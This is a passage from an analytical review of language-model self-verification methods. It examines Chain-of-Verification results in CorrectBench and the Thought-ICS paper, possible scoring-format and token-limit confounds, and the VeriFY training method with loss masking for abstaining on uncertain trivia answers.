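CorrectBench's starting scores are much lower than those in Samanta and colleagues' test, which doesn't show the gains. Samanta and colleagues' request for step-by-step reasoning in the first answer doesn't explain the gap in starting scores, because CorrectBench's own step-by-step scores for these models were only 12% to 24%.

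The answer format is one possible cause. Tie and colleagues told the models to put the final answer in a box. A scoring program could miss an answer outside the box, or one that gives a value when the answer key has a letter. CoVe's final prompt repeats the box instruction, so it could recover correct answers that the program would otherwise miss. Another method in the benchmark, RCI, has the model criticize and improve its answer, and asks for the improved version as "a single numerical number". That doesn't suit a choice between letters, and RCI scored only 20.0% on GPQA.

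Other evidence counts against format as the explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 all started above 25% and still gained nearly 18 points on average. The researchers also had people and GPT-4o judge ambiguous answers, which should have caught some formatting problems. It's also possible that the models never saw the four options, in which case 25% isn't the right comparison. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers presented or scored these questions, so format remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

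As a rough adjustment, counting every score below 25% as 25%, whether before or after CoVe, reduces the average gain from 18.85 to about 11.7 points. Even the adjusted gain may be too high, because a faulty format could also have lowered the scores that started above 25%.

The paper also reports its gains inconsistently. The text gives +23.24 points on GPQA and +5.28 on GSM8K, while the table gives +18.85 and +5.77. The table's figures are more reliable because they match the averages of the individual models' results. In the table, +5.28 is the figure for a different method, Self-Refine, so its use in the text may be a copying error. The +23.24 doesn't match any method's average.

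### Reasoning models in CorrectBench

Reasoning models often check and correct themselves as they work, so CoVe might help them less. Tie and colleagues classed four models as reasoning models but ran CoVe on only two, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-V3. For DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, they report only scores without CoVe. DeepSeek-V3 is a borderline case because it is an ordinary chat model, but its developers trained it partly on a reasoning model's output.

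| Test | DeepSeek-V3, plain | Change with CoVe | QwQ-32B, plain | Change with CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.35 | +20.82 | 10.85 | +13.76 |
| AQUA | 74.79 | +5.85 | 52.42 | +6.92 |
| GSM8K | 95.12 | −0.33 | 63.41 | +30.18 |
| HumanEval | 91.67 | −9.10 | 19.86 | +36.87 |
| MATH | 85.02 | −12.31 | 73.78 | −7.66 |
| HotpotQA | 89.29 | −0.57 | 62.43 | +13.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.35 | −0.01 | 82.78 | −9.82 |

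Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction methods add little to reasoning models because these models already correct themselves. DeepSeek-V3's results with CoVe roughly fit that conclusion on four of the tests, but its scores fell by 12 points on MATH and 9 on programming. Excluding the doubtful GPQA result, CoVe lowered the model's scores by 2.7 points on average.

QwQ-32B's large gains are hard to trust. Without verification, it scored 63% on school maths, well below the 82% of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model without QwQ's reasoning training. Its 20% on programming is even stranger. The researchers may have cut its long reasoning short or failed to find the answer in it, and a second pass could then have recovered answers the model had already worked out. This is a guess, but it fits the scores better than the idea that verification made QwQ much better at programming.

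### CoVe in the Thought-ICS paper

In February 2026, Samanta and colleagues compared CoVe with their own method on eight models and six tests. They used 100 problems per test, except for AMC23, which has only 40. For CoVe, each model wrote a step-by-step solution, planned two to four verification questions, answered each in a separate prompt, and revised the solution once. It received no feedback on whether the solution was right. The averages below come from the paper's results for each model.

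| Test | Type of answer | Before CoVe | After CoVe | Models better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | Free | 18.4 | 24.6 | 6 / 0 / 2 |
| AMC23 (competition maths) | Free | 39.1 | 45.0 | 4 / 2 / 2 |
| MATH, hardest level | Free | 33.1 | 35.4 | 3 / 1 / 4 |
| GPQA | Options | 33.6 | 34.3 | 3 / 2 / 3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Options | 78.6 | 75.6 | 1 / 2 / 5 |
| MathQA (arithmetic problems) | Options | 70.9 | 62.9 | 1 / 0 / 7 |

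Of the 48 combinations of model and test, CoVe raised the score in 18, left it unchanged in 7 and lowered it in 23. These counts are much closer than the CorrectBench averages to what Huang and colleagues would predict.

The improvement in competition maths came entirely from three models: Qwen 2.5 32B and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. The other five lost about 0.4 points on average across the three competition tests.

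Those three models may have gained as much from extra room to write as from verification. The researchers limited each solution to 2,048 tokens (fragments of text), or very roughly 1,500 words, which is little for a hard competition problem. When the models instead wrote one step at a time, which allowed much more text in total, their AIME scores before any correction rose from 21% to 61% for GPT-OSS 20B, from 24% to 65% for GPT-OSS 120B, and from 18% to 53% for Qwen 32B. Samanta and colleagues think separate steps help capable models organize their reasoning. But if many of the solutions written all at once ran out of space, CoVe's rewrite would also have helped by letting the model finish.

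Another comparison in the paper is consistent with this. The researchers had each model solve every problem ten times and took the most common answer. For Qwen 32B, this voting worked almost as well as CoVe, scoring 70.0% against 72.5% on AMC23 and 30% against 31% on AIME, so the model's gain from CoVe may come mostly from having another try. CoVe helped the GPT-OSS models, but voting didn't help them on either test, as one would expect if most of their attempts stopped too early. The paper doesn't report how many solutions reached the limit.

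CoVe lowered MathQA scores for seven of the eight models, by as much as 18 points. The scoring required an exact match, so some rewritten answers may have been marked wrong for giving a number where the key expected a letter. The verification answers may also have misled the models, because they were written without the problem in view.

The GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, so they're also relevant to the question CorrectBench left open. GPT-OSS 120B was the only model in the experiment that CoVe improved on every test, by 6.7 points on average. GPT-OSS 20B gained 3.4 points on average but lost 18 on MathQA. These results suggest that reasoning models can gain from CoVe, at least when they have little room to reason in the first answer. They don't show what happens when a reasoning model has as much room as it needs.

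### Training a model to verify

*Do I Really Know?* introduced VeriFY in February 2026, a method that trains a model to follow a routine like CoVe's. In the training examples, the model answers a trivia question, a verification question and then the trivia question again. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes the verification question and judges whether the two answers to the trivia question are consistent. If they are, the example ends with the answer. Otherwise, it ends with a refusal.

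The original model then trains on these examples until it can produce the whole sequence, including the question and the judgment, by itself.

Suppose a model is asked where Beethoven was born and first answers Vienna, then answers Bonn after the verification question. In VeriFY, the example ends with a refusal because the two answers are inconsistent, even though the second is right. CoVe could have replaced Vienna with Bonn, but VeriFY treats the disagreement only as a sign of uncertainty.

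Such an example includes the false statement that Beethoven was born in Vienna, and ordinary training on it would make the model more likely to write that. VeriFY avoids this with **loss masking**. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens in an example, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token. Masking leaves the tokens of the false statement out of the sum, so the model still receives the statement as input but doesn't learn to write it.

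*Do I Really Know?* compares three versions:

- **No masking** includes every part of the example in the loss.
- **Minimal masking** leaves out only the parts with wrong answers.
- **Span masking** leaves out everything up to and including the last wrong answer.

In the Beethoven example, both kinds of masking leave out only the first answer. If the second answer had been Salzburg, minimal masking would leave out Vienna and Salzburg. Span masking would leave out everything before the judgment, so the model would learn only to judge the answers inconsistent and decline.

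The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions. "Needless refusals" are refusals to answer questions that the untrained model got right.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0 | 22.0 | – |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
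| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 |

With span masking, wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 10.0%, while right ones fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. The model lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. Knowledge probing, which trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong, lost far more right answers. Self-consistency, which samples several answers and declines if they disagree, came close to VeriFY here but did much worse with some smaller models. It also has to generate several answers to every question instead of VeriFY's single, longer one.

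The evidence for masking is less clear. *Do I Really Know?* argues that training without it reinforces false statements. But in five of the eight models tested, the one without masking gave the fewest wrong answers of the three versions. Masking mainly made those models answer more often. In the other three models, including both Llama models, masking also reduced wrong answers.

The skill seems to depend on the model's own knowledge, and a model apparently can't learn where that knowledge ends from the mistakes of a very different model. When Gemma 2 9B trained on examples from Qwen 2.5 7B, it declined only 1.5% of the questions, and 79.9% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 77.8% before training. When it trained on examples from the smaller Gemma 2 2B, 85.6% of the answers it gave were right.

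VeriFY's training also has no examples that teach a model to doubt an error it makes every time. The researchers kept a wrong first answer only if the second answer was inconsistent with it. If the model wrongly said Vienna both times, they discarded the example because it couldn't teach consistency.

### Checking with the draft in context

When the researchers created the VeriFY examples, the model answered each verification question without its first answer in the context. After training, the model probably does see its first answer, because it learned to predict each part of an example from all the earlier parts, and masked answers stay in the context. If the trained model writes the whole sequence in one pass, as the method implies, it checks its draft with the draft in the context, like CoVe's joint variant. *Do I Really Know?* doesn't state this directly, so it is an inference from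 the training procedure.

The trained model may still copy its draft less than an ordinary model would. It was trained on verification answers that the model had originally produced without seeing the draft, so some of them contradict the wrong draft answer that precedes them. That could teach it to answer the question without relying on the draft. A simple test would be to remove the draft before the trained model answers its verification question and see whether the results improve. The published comparisons don't include such a test.

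A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning as one continuous text, so a tentative answer near the start is still in the context when the model checks it and may influence the check. Training seems to reduce this problem, since the reasoning models Tsui tested had little trouble correcting errors planted in their own replies. But those tests mostly used mathematics, where a model can redo the calculation. The tentative answer may have more influence when the model is trying to recall a fact such as a birthplace.

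A developer can still put a reasoning model's verification questions in separate prompts that omit the draft. Neither CorrectBench nor the Thought-ICS paper compares this with leaving the draft in the context, so they don't show whether hiding the draft still helps a model that has learned to check itself.
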